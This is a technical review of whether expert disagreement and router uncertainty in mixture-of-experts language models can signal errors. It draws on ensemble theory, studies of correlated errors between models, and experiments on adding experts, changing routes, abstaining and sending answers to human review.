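Mutual information and expert variance can distinguish disagreement between experts from uncertainty they share, but predictive entropy can't. The two measures respond in opposite ways as the gate becomes more confident. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the gate's weights, so it falls towards zero as one expert takes all the weight. Expert variance counts both experts equally, so it rises as the combined prediction moves away from the expert with little weight. Expert variance would therefore be better for detecting a confident mistake by the gate, provided the low-weight expert's prediction is informative.

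No uncertainty measure did best in every experiment. On images of road types that neither expert had trained on, the mixtures' uncertainty matched their accuracy better than an ensemble's did on every calibration measure except one. Predictive entropy gave the most consistent improvement, mutual information was less reliable, and expert variance consistently did worse. Calibration may be an unfair test for expert variance, since a variance isn't a probability of error. When Pavlitska and colleagues added blur, noise and other corruptions to the images, expert variance matched errors best among the mixture's measures at each severity level, but mutual information had the highest score when they varied the uncertainty threshold.

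The gate's entropy barely differed between familiar and unfamiliar road types. In a further experiment, all the experts trained on the same images and did not specialise. These mixtures were slightly less accurate than ensembles and generally no better calibrated, so the advantage on unfamiliar roads may depend on experts having distinct domains.

Fonseca and colleagues cite this study as evidence that disagreement captures a model's epistemic uncertainty. The support is weaker than they suggest, because the most reliable measure on unfamiliar roads was predictive entropy, which also rises when the experts make the same uncertain prediction for a pixel. The study also compared complete predictions, while InnerExpert compares vectors that its host models normally add together.

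In object detection, disagreements between experts can be counted. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on daytime driving images and another on night-time images. In one version, each expert was more accurate than the other in its own domain. On a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, the night expert scored 54.8 on night images and the day expert scored 50.4. On daytime images, the night expert scored 51.3 and the day expert scored 60.5.

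Each expert draws boxes around the objects it detects. The study counted the objects that both experts found and labeled the same, those they both found but labeled differently, and those that only one expert found. The figures are averages per image, and the last column gives the share of objects on which the experts disagreed in any way.

| Images | Full agreement | Different labels | Night expert only | Day expert only | Share with disagreement |
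|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 16.12 | 0.29 | 2.97 | 5.63 | 36% |
| Night | 14.78 | 0.09 | 3.29 | 3.90 | 33% |
| Dawn or dusk | 15.95 | 0.21 | 3.00 | 4.69 | 33% |
| Time not recorded | 7.81 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 2.28 | 33% |

Nearly all the disagreement is about whether an object is present, so a monitor that compared only the labels of objects both experts found would miss almost all of it.

Neither expert had trained on images from dawn or dusk or on images with no recorded time. Pavlitska and colleagues interpret the many one-sided detections on these images as a sign of greater ambiguity. But the experts disagreed on about a third of the objects in these images, no more than in the familiar ones. This is a weak test of disagreement as a warning signal, because the unfamiliar images were not especially hard. A detector trained on both day and night images scored 78.8 on images with no recorded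 time, compared with 60.8 on daytime images.

Even on night images, most of the detections made by only one expert came from the day expert, although the night expert was more accurate overall. Some of the day expert's extra detections may be real objects that the night expert missed, and others may be false alarms. The study did not check either expert's unmatched detections against the true objects.

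## What agreement and disagreement reveal about error

If two detectors disagree about whether a car is present, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Nor does it show whether a system that combines them will get the right result. For numerical predictions, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact formula that connects disagreement and error. Let $t$ be the true value, $V_i$ the prediction of network $i$, $w_i$ a set of positive weights that sum to one, and $\bar V$ the weighted average of the predictions. Then

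$$(t - \bar V)^2 = \sum_i w_i (t - V_i)^2 - \sum_i w_i (V_i - \bar V)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. This follows from writing each member's error $t - V_i$ as $(t - \bar V) + (\bar V - V_i)$, squaring it and taking the weighted average. The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from the average sum to zero.

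The table applies the formula to three pairs of predictions with equal weights, when the true value is 10.

| Predictions | Average | Average member error | Spread | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 12 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 and 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 13 and 17 | 15 | 29 | 4 | 25 |

The predictions 8 and 12 disagree, yet their average, 10, is exactly right. The predictions 13 and 13 agree, but their average has a squared error of 9. The predictions 13 and 17 disagree exactly as much as 8 and 12, but their average has a squared error of 25. We therefore can't infer the error of the average from the spread. The spread sets a minimum for the members' average error, because the left-hand side of the formula can't be negative. As Krogh and Vedelsby point out, a large spread always means a large average member error, but that error can also be large when the spread is small.

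The formula even makes disagreement look desirable. If the members' average error stays the same, a larger spread makes the combined prediction more accurate.

### Why disagreement can warn of errors in ensembles

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is a useful warning because networks that have all learned the same examples well make predictions close to the truth near those examples, and so close to one another. A large spread therefore indicates an input unlike the training examples. Krogh and Vedelsby fitted five networks to a square wave and found that the spread followed the error closely, though not perfectly. They also used the spread to choose new training examples, each time adding the input with the largest spread among 800 random ones. Over 40 runs, this gave clearly lower errors than adding examples at random.

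When the predictions are probabilities, the mutual-information measure from the driving study serves a similar purpose. It separates epistemic uncertainty (doubt about the right probabilities) from aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the data).

A simpler measure, the disagreement rate, is how often two networks give different answers. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that this rate can estimate how often the networks are wrong, without needing the correct answers. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks with different training images and random starting weights got 33.6% of new images wrong and disagreed on 34.8%. When only the starting weights differed, the networks got 33.7% wrong but disagreed on 30.7%. Sharing training data made the networks agree more without making them more accurate.

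Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average over training runs if the ensemble is calibrated on the test data. Calibration means that whenever a fraction $q$ of the networks chooses an answer, that answer is right in a fraction $q$ of such cases. Suppose there are two possible answers, and 80% of networks choose answer A on a group of images. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the time, whatever the correct answers are. How often a network is wrong depends on how often A is right.

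| Share of images where A is right | Two networks disagree | A network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (calibrated) | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 68% |

The condition is demanding, and checking it requires the correct answers that the method was meant to avoid needing. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, therefore call the approach circular, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened as disagreement increased, even on familiar kinds of image, and was worse still on a dataset that adds images of the same classes from another source. The theorem is therefore least reliable when inputs are unfamiliar or the networks disagree often, which is when a warning matters most.

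Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem holds for any single classifier with suitably calibrated probabilities, not only for ensembles. The disagreement rate is then the error rate that the classifier's own probabilities predict, and it mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. In their experiments, errors still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement was a useful sign of error in these ensembles, even though the proposed theory doesn't fully explain why.

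The equality also concerns error rates over a whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which many images had more disagreement than error and many others had less, so the differences cancelled out. This cancellation doesn't help a monitor that has to flag individual tokens.

### Conditions that experts inside one model don't meet

Experts inside one model learn from different tokens, so they lack the shared training that makes disagreement informative in an ensemble. Suppose expert A has trained on tokens like the current one and returns the correct value of 10, while expert C has not and returns 4. The variance of their outputs is 9 and their average squared error is 18, but all of the error comes from C. Routing the token to A alone was correct, because averaging the two outputs would have given 7. Comparing experts is fairer near a boundary that moved during training, because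 both may have processed similar tokens there.

The outputs of experts that run together also aren't separate attempts at the same answer. The ambiguity formula works for vectors if squared distances replace squared differences. In the earlier example, two experts return (2, 0) and (0, 2) because the next layer needs (1, 1). Each has a squared error of 2 and the spread is also 2, so the error of the average is zero. The formula therefore counts individual errors that do no harm.

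Joint training can increase disagreement without improving the combined output. The training loss depends on that output, so it does not directly limit differences that cancel out. Predictions of 3 and 17 have the same average as 8 and 12, but their variance is 49 instead of 4. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that ensembles trained together on their combined error developed artificial diversity of this general kind, and that they usually performed worse than ensembles with separately trained members.

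Even a mixture that fits its data well may leave its individual experts poorly determined. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, study an idealised mixture in which each observation comes from one of $K$ active experts, with added noise. Their guarantee for the mixture as a whole doesn't depend on how much the experts differ. For several active experts, the guarantee for each expert's error contains the additional factor

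$$\Delta^{-(2K-2)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest average difference between any two experts' functions. If everything else stays the same, halving $\Delta$ makes the bound on the error 4 times larger with two active experts and 16,384 times larger with eight. These are upper bounds, so actual errors could be much smaller. But language models add their experts' outputs together, which probably makes it even harder to pin down each one.

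Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees for sparse routing cover an expert only on inputs where it is active, so they do not extend to a runner-up expert that a monitor runs purely for comparison.

Finally, all the experts in a layer receive the same hidden state, whereas the networks in an ordinary ensemble share training data but each process the input from the beginning. If earlier layers have already represented "net" in the wrong sense, running more experts doesn't provide an independent interpretation of the sentence. These differences make it unsurprising that expert similarity in InnerExpert was not a consistent warning sign across models.

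### The tension in Mars's argument

Mars rejects ensembles as a safeguard because the same misleading words can lead several experts to a confident consensus on a wrong answer. He adds that experts in one model share an architecture and have overlapping training data, so they are likely to fail together. Yet the first remedy he proposes is to run several experts and look for disagreement. If misled experts make the same mistake, this check will miss the errors it is meant to expose.

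Mars replies that disagreement covers only cases where experts with comparable router scores give different outputs. On his network-effects question, for instance, the networking and graph-theory experts apply different causal models, so their conflict could expose the problem. He treats a consensus around a wrong causal model as a separate case, which makes his position consistent but limits what the signal can detect.

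Checking for disagreement among experts misses two kinds of error. The first is the confident mistake that motivates the proposal, where no other expert scores close enough to the chosen one for a comparison. The second is when experts with comparable scores are wrong in the same way, which can also happen. For example, a networking expert and a server administration expert might score equally on the fishing-net question, and both would produce answers about computers.

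His signs of a coverage gap have a related weakness. They include both high disagreement among experts and forced consensus around an unsuitable model, so neither agreement nor disagreement rules out a gap. Showing that the model they agree on is unsuitable requires evidence other than their agreement.

Mars also says that disagreement rates provide a warning during use without any correct answers. A monitor can count disagreements without them, but as with the ensembles that Kirsch and Gal criticise, correct answers are needed to learn how many disagreements are errors and how many errors involve no disagreement. Mars suggests a suitable test. He predicts that on labelled boundary cases, the answers a system gives after abstaining from doubtful ones should be much more accurate than those of a single expert. Errors on which the experts agree would remain among those answers and lower their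 accuracy.

### How often whole language models share mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors much more directly between whole language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42.3% on the larger one. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33.3% and 12.7%.

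Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. The questions may be part of the explanation, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would make even unrelated models agree more often than they would by chance. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two good models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

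Voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, although the weaker models in the panel may also have contributed.

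At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study interprets as the group knowing the answers. But if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The gap between the vote's accuracy and that 98.4% therefore doesn't measure how much knowledge the group fails to use because of correlation between the models.

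One can express correlation as a loss of independent opinions. If $M$ predictors have equally variable errors and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent predictors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models that judged other models' outputs. The formula gives 3.5 effective judges, which matches their figure. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored the shared errors.

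Forecasts of real events showed a much higher correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the correlation may come from the events themselves. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, every forecaster who correctly gave it 70% is off by 0.7, even if they have nothing else in common.

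Correlation also weakens disagreement as a warning. If the errors average zero across questions and have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected spread is

$$\sigma^2 (1 - \rho)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)$$

If three predictors are independent, their spread is two thirds of the average member error, but it falls to 15% if their correlation is 0.77. The predictors share the rest of the error, as with the two predictions of 13.

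*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these two parts by asking models for rough numerical estimates several times. Across the four sets of questions, errors in two answers from the same model had correlations between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. A model's repeated answers to any one question varied almost independently around their own average, but that average could be far from the truth. Asking again therefore shows how much the answers vary, but not how far their average is from the truth. Combining different models didn't reliably help either. On two of the four sets, it left their average bias unchanged, whereas independent biases would have shrunk to about a quarter.

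These results are a good reason not to treat agreement among experts as proof that an answer is correct. Whole models can make many of the same mistakes even though they exchange no information while they run. Experts inside one model also share a hidden state, so any mistake already in it affects them all.

These figures don't apply directly to experts, however, because an expert's vector can't be marked right or wrong as a whole model's answer can. Experts also learn from different tokens, which could make their errors less alike than those of whole models with similar training data. A comparable figure could come from taking tokens that the standard route predicts wrongly and counting how often alternative routes lead to the same wrong prediction. Yoon and colleagues' method of substituting routes would work for this, but their published results compare the probability of the correct token,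 not which wrong tokens the routes predict.

### The four combinations

Whether experts agree and whether the model's final output is right are separate questions, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | The experts may all suit the input | The experts share a mistake, or the error arose elsewhere; no alarm |
| Experts disagree | The experts divide the work, or their errors cancel; false alarm | At least one expert may be unsuitable; useful alarm |

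Agreement between models is evidence that an answer is right when their mistakes tend to differ. Independent models can all reach the one correct answer to a maths problem, while their errors lead them to many different wrong ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses this idea in a mathematical model of voting, where consensus becomes more accurate as errors become less correlated. The reasoning doesn't apply directly to experts' vectors, because a layer can produce the same useful sum from many different combinations of outputs.

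A detector based on disagreement can't catch an error when every model gives the same wrong answer, however low its alarm threshold. *LLMs as a Jury* calls the probability of such an error the "shared-error floor". Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and each wrong answer has a 90% chance of being the same tempting one. If the models err independently, all three give that answer on about 0.6% of questions. If they always err on the same questions, the figure is 14.6%.

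Experts in the same layer probably often disagree when the output is right, since their vectors differ even when the layer works as intended. When the experts disagree and the output is wrong, an alarm is justified, but it doesn't identify the cause. The experts may have conflicted because the router chose badly, or they may have divided the work normally while an error elsewhere in the model made the output wrong.

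## Choosing a response when a signal fires

A signal that doesn't identify its cause can still be useful if the response works for several causes. The table compares six responses using Mars's distinction between routing-induced failures and coverage-induced failures, in which no suitable expert exists.

| Response | Failure it can repair | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run more experts | Routing-induced, if a suitable expert ranks just below the selected ones | More expert computation | Unsuitable experts dilute a good output |
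| Change the route | Routing-induced | Finding a better route | A worse route replaces a good one |
| Use a general model | Both, if its training covers the input | A second model | It makes the same mistake, or knows less than the specialist |
| Ask for context | Routing-induced, if the wording was ambiguous | The user's time | The question misses the ambiguity or annoys the user |
| Abstain | Neither, but it withholds the wrong answer | Lost correct answers | Confident mistakes still get through |
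| Send it to a person | Both, if the person knows the right field | Staff time and delay | The reviewer accepts a fluent wrong answer |

Running more experts and changing the route both happen inside a layer, before the token moves to the next one. The other responses apply to a whole question or answer, so the monitor must first combine its readings from many layers and tokens.

### From tokens to answers

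A monitor could average its readings, take the largest, or count how many exceed a threshold. Suppose it has already combined each token's readings across layers into one score and is comparing three answers of ten tokens each.

| Answer | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one at 0.9, nine at 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | ten at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | four at 0.6, six at 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 4 |

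Answer A is the most doubtful by the maximum, B by the mean and C by the count. The best measure depends on the kind of error. A wrong date may take up only one or two tokens, so the maximum can catch it while the mean dilutes it. An answer about servers to a question about fishing nets is wrong throughout, which should favour the mean or the count. But the signal could fade after the first few words, because once an answer is about servers, more server vocabulary looks normal.

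Like the maximum, the number of flagged tokens tends to rise with an answer's length. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tokens independently, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, and a 500-token answer has a 99% chance. Requiring 12 flags in the longer answer lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.5%, but an error in only one or two tokens can no longer trigger the alarm by itself. In practice, neighbouring tokens often trigger flags together, so operators should set thresholds using whole answers of similar length.

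The three methods also differ in when they give a result. The mean over the whole answer is available only at the end, when the user may already have read most of it. With a running maximum or count, the system can stop the answer partway through.

In CARE, their method for choosing how many experts to run, Saliencro and colleagues average the router's normalised entropy and the experts' disagreement over all tokens, then give the two averages equal weight. Neither they nor Fonseca and colleagues compare the mean, the maximum and a count on the same answers.

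One solution to the maximum's dependence on length is to calibrate the maximum itself. Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, train a small network to predict the risk that remains after a layer has run a given number of experts. On each held-out example, they find the largest amount by which the network underestimated this risk at any position:

$$s_n = \max_{j,k}\,\big[R_{jk} - \hat R_{jk}\big]_+$$

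Here $j$ is a token in a particular layer, $k$ is the number of experts run, $R$ is the true risk and $\hat R$ is the predicted risk. They then add a high percentile of these maxima to every prediction. If they use the 95th percentile, then in at least 95% of new examples from the same source as the held-out ones, no token's true risk will exceed its adjusted prediction in any layer. One badly predicted token is enough to give an example a large maximum, so the adjustment may be too large to be useful. The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of input, which a coverage alarm is meant to detect.

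### Running more experts

*Harder Tasks Need More Experts*, the 2024 precedent for Mars's proposal, describes a rule that adds experts, starting with the most probable, until their router probabilities total at least 0.4. If the top expert has a probability of 0.5, it runs alone. If the highest probabilities are 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, four experts run. A model with this rule used an average of 1.76 experts per token and averaged 42.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for a model that always runs two experts.

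Extra computation during use can't explain this improvement, because the adaptive model used less. But the researchers trained both models from scratch, and the adaptive one ran more experts early in training and had an added penalty on router entropy. The gain came mostly from two benchmarks, where scores rose by 2.3 and 1.5 points, while one score fell by 0.5. When the researchers raised the threshold on a finished model, performance levelled off, so adding experts alone did little.

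More recent work mainly uses router uncertainty to save computation. *GeMoE* (Cai, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor to assign between one and eight experts to each token in models that process images and text, giving more to tokens with higher router entropy. On average, the models kept 99.5% of their original performance while the sparsity of expert activation improved by 36.5%. This is a good result for efficiency, but it doesn't show that extra experts correct errors.

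Cai and colleagues also tested whether router entropy predicts when using more experts helps. They ran 4,000 science questions through a model called MolmoE, first with two experts per token and then with eight, and sorted the questions by average router entropy. Using eight experts was clearly better on high-entropy questions, but it made little difference on low-entropy ones and sometimes lowered accuracy.

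MolmoE is built on OLMoE, which normally selects eight experts, so this test measures the harm from removing experts rather than the benefit of adding them. The result is partly explained by the fact that removing experts discards more weight when the weight is spread evenly. Keeping two of eight equally weighted experts discards 75% of the weight, while keeping two that hold 95% of it discards only 5%. High entropy may therefore mark tokens that need all their usual experts rather than tokens that need different ones.

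The theory in *GeMoE* also leaves out the possibility that an extra expert does harm. It treats the layer's probability for the correct answer as the sum of the experts' probabilities multiplied by their router weights, so adding an expert can only raise it. Suppose two experts each have a weight of 0.5 and assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct answer. Adding the second expert raises the sum from 0.4 to 0.5. But many models rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to one, and in those models adding the second expert lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5.

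These methods follow the router's ranking, which limits the errors they can correct. In the four-expert layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 for A, B and C, adding C gives it a weight of 0.20. If A's score were 5, C would get a weight of only 0.016. Extra experts can therefore help when the router's top scores are close, but they hardly change the output when the router scores a wrong expert far above the others.

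CARE tries to handle confident mistakes by adding up to two experts when those already chosen disagree. But if one expert's probability reaches the threshold by itself, only that expert runs at first. There is then no disagreement to detect, so CARE adds no others, even in a case like Mars, where the check is needed.

In *Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Saliencro and colleagues make a useful argument against treating every uncertain token alike. Suppose two tokens have the same entropy and a remaining risk of 0.5. Another expert would lower the risk to 0.1 for one token and to 0.49 for the other. The extra computation should go to the first, although an entropy threshold can't distinguish them. They define the remaining risk as

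$$R_k = \mathrm{KL}(p_N \,\|\, p_k) + \beta\,\big[\ell(p_k, y) - \ell(p_N, y)\big]_+$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction with $k$ experts, $p_N$ is the prediction with all $N$, $\ell$ is the loss on the correct answer $y$, and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term is zero when the two predictions are identical.

This risk measures only what the remaining experts could contribute. If every expert makes the same wrong prediction, both terms are zero, so a coverage gap looks as safe as a correct answer. The method therefore needs a separate network to predict whether the final answer is wrong, and it abstains when the predicted risk of error is too high. The argument for separating the two risks is sound, but the reported results are hard to trust. On each of the four benchmarks listed, the scores of four rival methods are spaced exactly 0.3 points apart, and the new method beats the best of them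 by exactly 0.6.

The number of active experts also does not necessarily indicate an unfamiliar input. *Elbow-Based MoE Routing* (2026) sets this number by finding where the router's sorted probabilities drop sharply. Nearly all the probability curves had such a drop, largely regardless of input type or layer.

A system can also respond with more whole answers. *Adaptive Multi-Expert Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Routing and Uncertainty-Guided Aggregation* (2026) uses a router that estimates the probability $p$ that a problem is hard. Its uncertainty score is

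$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|\big)$$

When $U$ is 0.55 or above, each expert generates two candidate answers. With entropy in bits, $U$ is 0.56 if $p$ is 0.8 and 0.33 if $p$ is 0.9. $U$ therefore falls as the router becomes more certain that a problem is hard, so it measures doubt about the difficulty label rather than difficulty itself. Generating more candidates also can't correct a mistake that all of them share.

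These studies don't show that adding experts repairs misrouting. The 2024 gain came with less computation during inference, but it may reflect better allocation, different training or both. The savings in *GeMoE* show that many tokens need fewer experts than usual. To isolate the effect of better routes, researchers would have to hold the number of experts fixed and change only which ones run.

### Changing the route

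There is some reason to try this response. Yoon and colleagues found better routes for hard tokens in hindsight, and retraining the router brought small gains. It is harder to decide which routes to change without knowing the next token.

Gu (2026) tested this directly in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*. Gu disturbed the routing by simulating 4-bit quantisation of the key-value cache, which stores the attention vectors of earlier tokens. Quantisation saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. The router's own weights and arithmetic stayed at their usual precision, but the rounding errors altered the hidden states that reached it and so changed some routes.

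Gu measured the damage by running OLMoE with every combination of clean or rounded cache and clean or changed routes. To restore a clean route, Gu forced the model to use the experts and weights from the run without rounding. The share of the damage due to routing is

$$\frac{L(\text{rounded cache, changed routes}) - L(\text{rounded cache, clean routes})}{L(\text{rounded cache, changed routes}) - L(\text{clean cache, clean routes})}$$

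where $L$ is the average loss per token. The main estimate was 31%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 41%, and five repeat runs averaged 31.3%. A separate rerun gave 23%, from a routing loss of 0.0175 nats out of a total of 0.0757. With a clean cache, the changed routes added only 0.0092 nats. The harm from a changed route therefore depends partly on the other errors around it.

The router margin was useful for detecting whether a token's route had changed (AUROC 0.772). But it was no better than guessing at distinguishing harmful changes from helpful ones (AUROC 0.490). About 57% of the changes were harmful.

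Gu then restored clean routes for selected tokens and measured how much of the routing damage this repaired. One method selected tokens by margin, another selected the same number at random, and a third selected them using true labels of which tokens the changed routes had harmed. The table gives the share of damage repaired, with 95% intervals.

| Basis for selecting tokens | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
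|---|---|---|
| Router margin | 3.6% (1.4–5.9) | 4.3% (2.8–5.7) |
| Random | 8.4% (5.7–11.1) | 6.1% (4.1–8.1) |
| True labels | 8.9% (6.4–11.4) | 8.4% (6.4–10.6) |

Selecting by margin did worse than selecting at random on both models, by 1.8 percentage points on DeepSeek (interval 0.1 to 3.5). This may be because a small margin marks a near-tie at the bottom of the selection, where the swapped experts often have little weight, so restoring them would change little.

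Selecting by the true labels gave no clear advantage over random selection on OLMoE, where the difference was 0.4 points and could easily be chance. On DeepSeek it repaired 2.3 points more, with an interval of 0.9 to 3.7. Even correct labels can help this little because they record what happens to a token when Gu restores *every* route. Restoring only some leaves changed routes at other tokens, and these can still affect the hidden state. Gu acknowledges that the labels don't predict the effect of each repair on its own, and therefore ran every selection method instead of adding up the labels.

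Other router signals didn't reliably identify harmful routing changes either. Gu trained several classifiers, including one that used 80 measurements from all 16 layers, but their AUROCs on 2,553 changed tokens ranged from 0.504 to 0.522, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor on one layer also misses routing changes in other layers. Among tokens whose route in the monitored layer stayed the same, 55% did worse because of those changes.

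The layer equations suggest why the direction is so hard to predict. If expert C replaces expert B with the same weight $g$, the loss changes by approximately

$$g\,\nabla_h C \cdot \big(E_C(x) - E_B(x)\big)$$

where $\nabla_h C$ is the gradient of the loss, as before. The margin contains neither the experts' outputs nor the gradient. Comparing the two outputs would show how large the change could be, but the gradient depends on the next token, which the model doesn't yet know. Expert disagreement might therefore identify the route changes that matter without showing which are harmful. Gu didn't test it.

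Suppressing route changes in general doesn't help much, because many of them are beneficial. On DeepSeek, harmful changes raised the loss by 0.204 nats and beneficial ones lowered it by 0.182, so they nearly cancelled out. On OLMoE, smoothing the boundaries between routes improved the loss by only 0.0025 nats.

The repair also requires information that a deployed model may not have. A clean route comes from running the model with an unrounded cache, which defeats the purpose of rounding. Gu instead tried a reference based on clean routes from only the opening part of each text. This repaired 23% of the routing damage on OLMoE and 46% on DeepSeek, but had no clear effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

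The study is a preprint by Gu, an independent researcher, who calls it a pilot. Most measurements used 96 text sequences, and the repair tests used 384. The study covers only one kind of disturbance, simulated rounding. A real 4-bit cache caused only about a ninth as much damage as the simulation, and the share due to routing was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The simulated rounding did not clearly lower accuracy on 500 ARC-Easy questions. Gu checked three predictions on reserved data, and two held. The third was a strict limit on how much repair with the true labels could recover, and the upper end of the interval narrowly exceeded it.

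The negative result applies only to the router statistics that Gu tested, not to detectors that read the full hidden state. It also provides little evidence about Mars's confident mistakes, because rounding errors mostly change routes that were already close to a boundary. The study treats the route chosen before rounding as correct, even if it was a bad choice. The result is still a strong reason not to change routes automatically whenever the margin is small.

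Choosing whole models by uncertainty has a similar weakness. Toure and colleagues found that uncertainty helped to shortlist useful encoders for a new dataset, but the shortlisted encoders that reconstructed the data best weren't consistently the best for forecasting.

### A readable warning without a repair

Router scores can indicate an error even if changing them doesn't fix it. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) gave nine mixture-of-experts models 290 pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. In each pair, one solution was correct through a given step, and the other had its first error at that step. The models had to judge whether the step was correct. A simple classifier trained on the router scores distinguished correct steps from wrong ones in eight of the nine models, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.88.

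Du and colleagues then copied router scores from one solution into the model's processing of another, without changing the text, and measured how this affected the model's preference for "incorrect" over "correct". In every model, replacing the scores in all layers changed this preference more than random changes of the same size did.

If exchanging the router scores of a correct and a wrong solution moves the model's judgment of each towards the other's label, that alone doesn't show that the judgment follows the correctness information in the scores. Suppose the model's preference for "incorrect" is −1 on the correct solution and +1 on the wrong one, and the exchange moves both to 0. Each preference has moved towards the other solution's label, but any disturbance that made the model less decisive would have the same effect.

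To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers kept one solution fixed and inserted router scores from either a correct or a wrong step in another problem. If the judgment followed correctness, scores from the wrong step should have made "incorrect" more likely. Replacing scores in a single layer made no clear difference in any model, and replacing them in all layers made a clear difference in only one. Copying the residual stream after a layer made a difference in eight models, so the method could detect such an effect.

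The models' judgments therefore seem to depend on information in the residual stream that the router scores also reflect, but changing the scores doesn't reliably change the judgments in the right direction. Du and colleagues copied scores from other solutions and didn't search for better routes, so their experiment doesn't directly test repair. It also covers only judgments about reasoning steps, on which the models were between 57% and 79% accurate.

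The classifier's AUROC of at least 0.80 in eight models is compatible with Gu's result near 0.5 because the labels differ. A wrong reasoning step can leave a recognisable pattern in the router scores even if routing didn't cause the error. A monitor could use that pattern to request a second opinion or withhold an answer, but using it to choose different experts would require separate evidence.

### General models and requests for context

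A general model can help in both of Mars's failure types if it knows the subject. *Entropy-Aware Domain-Routed Mixture-of-Experts Speech-LLM Framework* (2026) applies this idea to speech recognition for children and adults, whose voices can be hard to assign to one age group. It blends the specialists' output with that of a shared expert trained on all groups:

$$z = (1 - H)\,z_{\text{specialists}} + H\,z_{\text{shared}}$$

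where $H$ is the router's normalised entropy. With two specialists at 50% each, the shared expert provides the whole output. At 90% and 10% it has a weight of 0.47, and at 99% and 1% only 0.08. The transition is smooth, so a small change in the router's probabilities doesn't cause a sudden change in the output. But a confident mistake still gets almost no help from the general expert.

Sending the whole question to a separate general model bypasses the specialist router, but the general model may still repeat the specialist's error, because different language models often make the same mistakes. Frequent false alarms would also move many questions from a capable specialist to a model that may know less about the subject.

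Asking the user for context is the only response that can obtain information missing from the original question. In Mars's example, the system could ask, "Do you mean a fishing net or a computer network?" The reply would change the hidden states in every layer, so it could correct a misreading that began before the router. Asking works well when the system is interactive and the user knows what was ambiguous, but it can't supply knowledge that no expert has.

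Mars proposes asking the user for more context but doesn't test this. A general request such as "Please provide more context" may only prompt the user to repeat the question, so the monitor would need to identify the competing meanings as well as detect doubt. An operator could test whether requests help by comparing answers after a specific question, after a general request and with no request.

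### Abstention and human review

Mars recommends abstaining when a failure is caused by a gap in coverage, because choosing another expert can't help when none is suitable. Abstaining also works when the cause is unknown, since it withholds a wrong answer whether the fault lies in routing, coverage or another part of the model.

Whether it is worthwhile depends on the consequences. If an answer is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong answer costs $c_w$ and abstaining costs $c_a$, abstention has the lower expected cost when

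$$p > \frac{c_a}{c_w}$$

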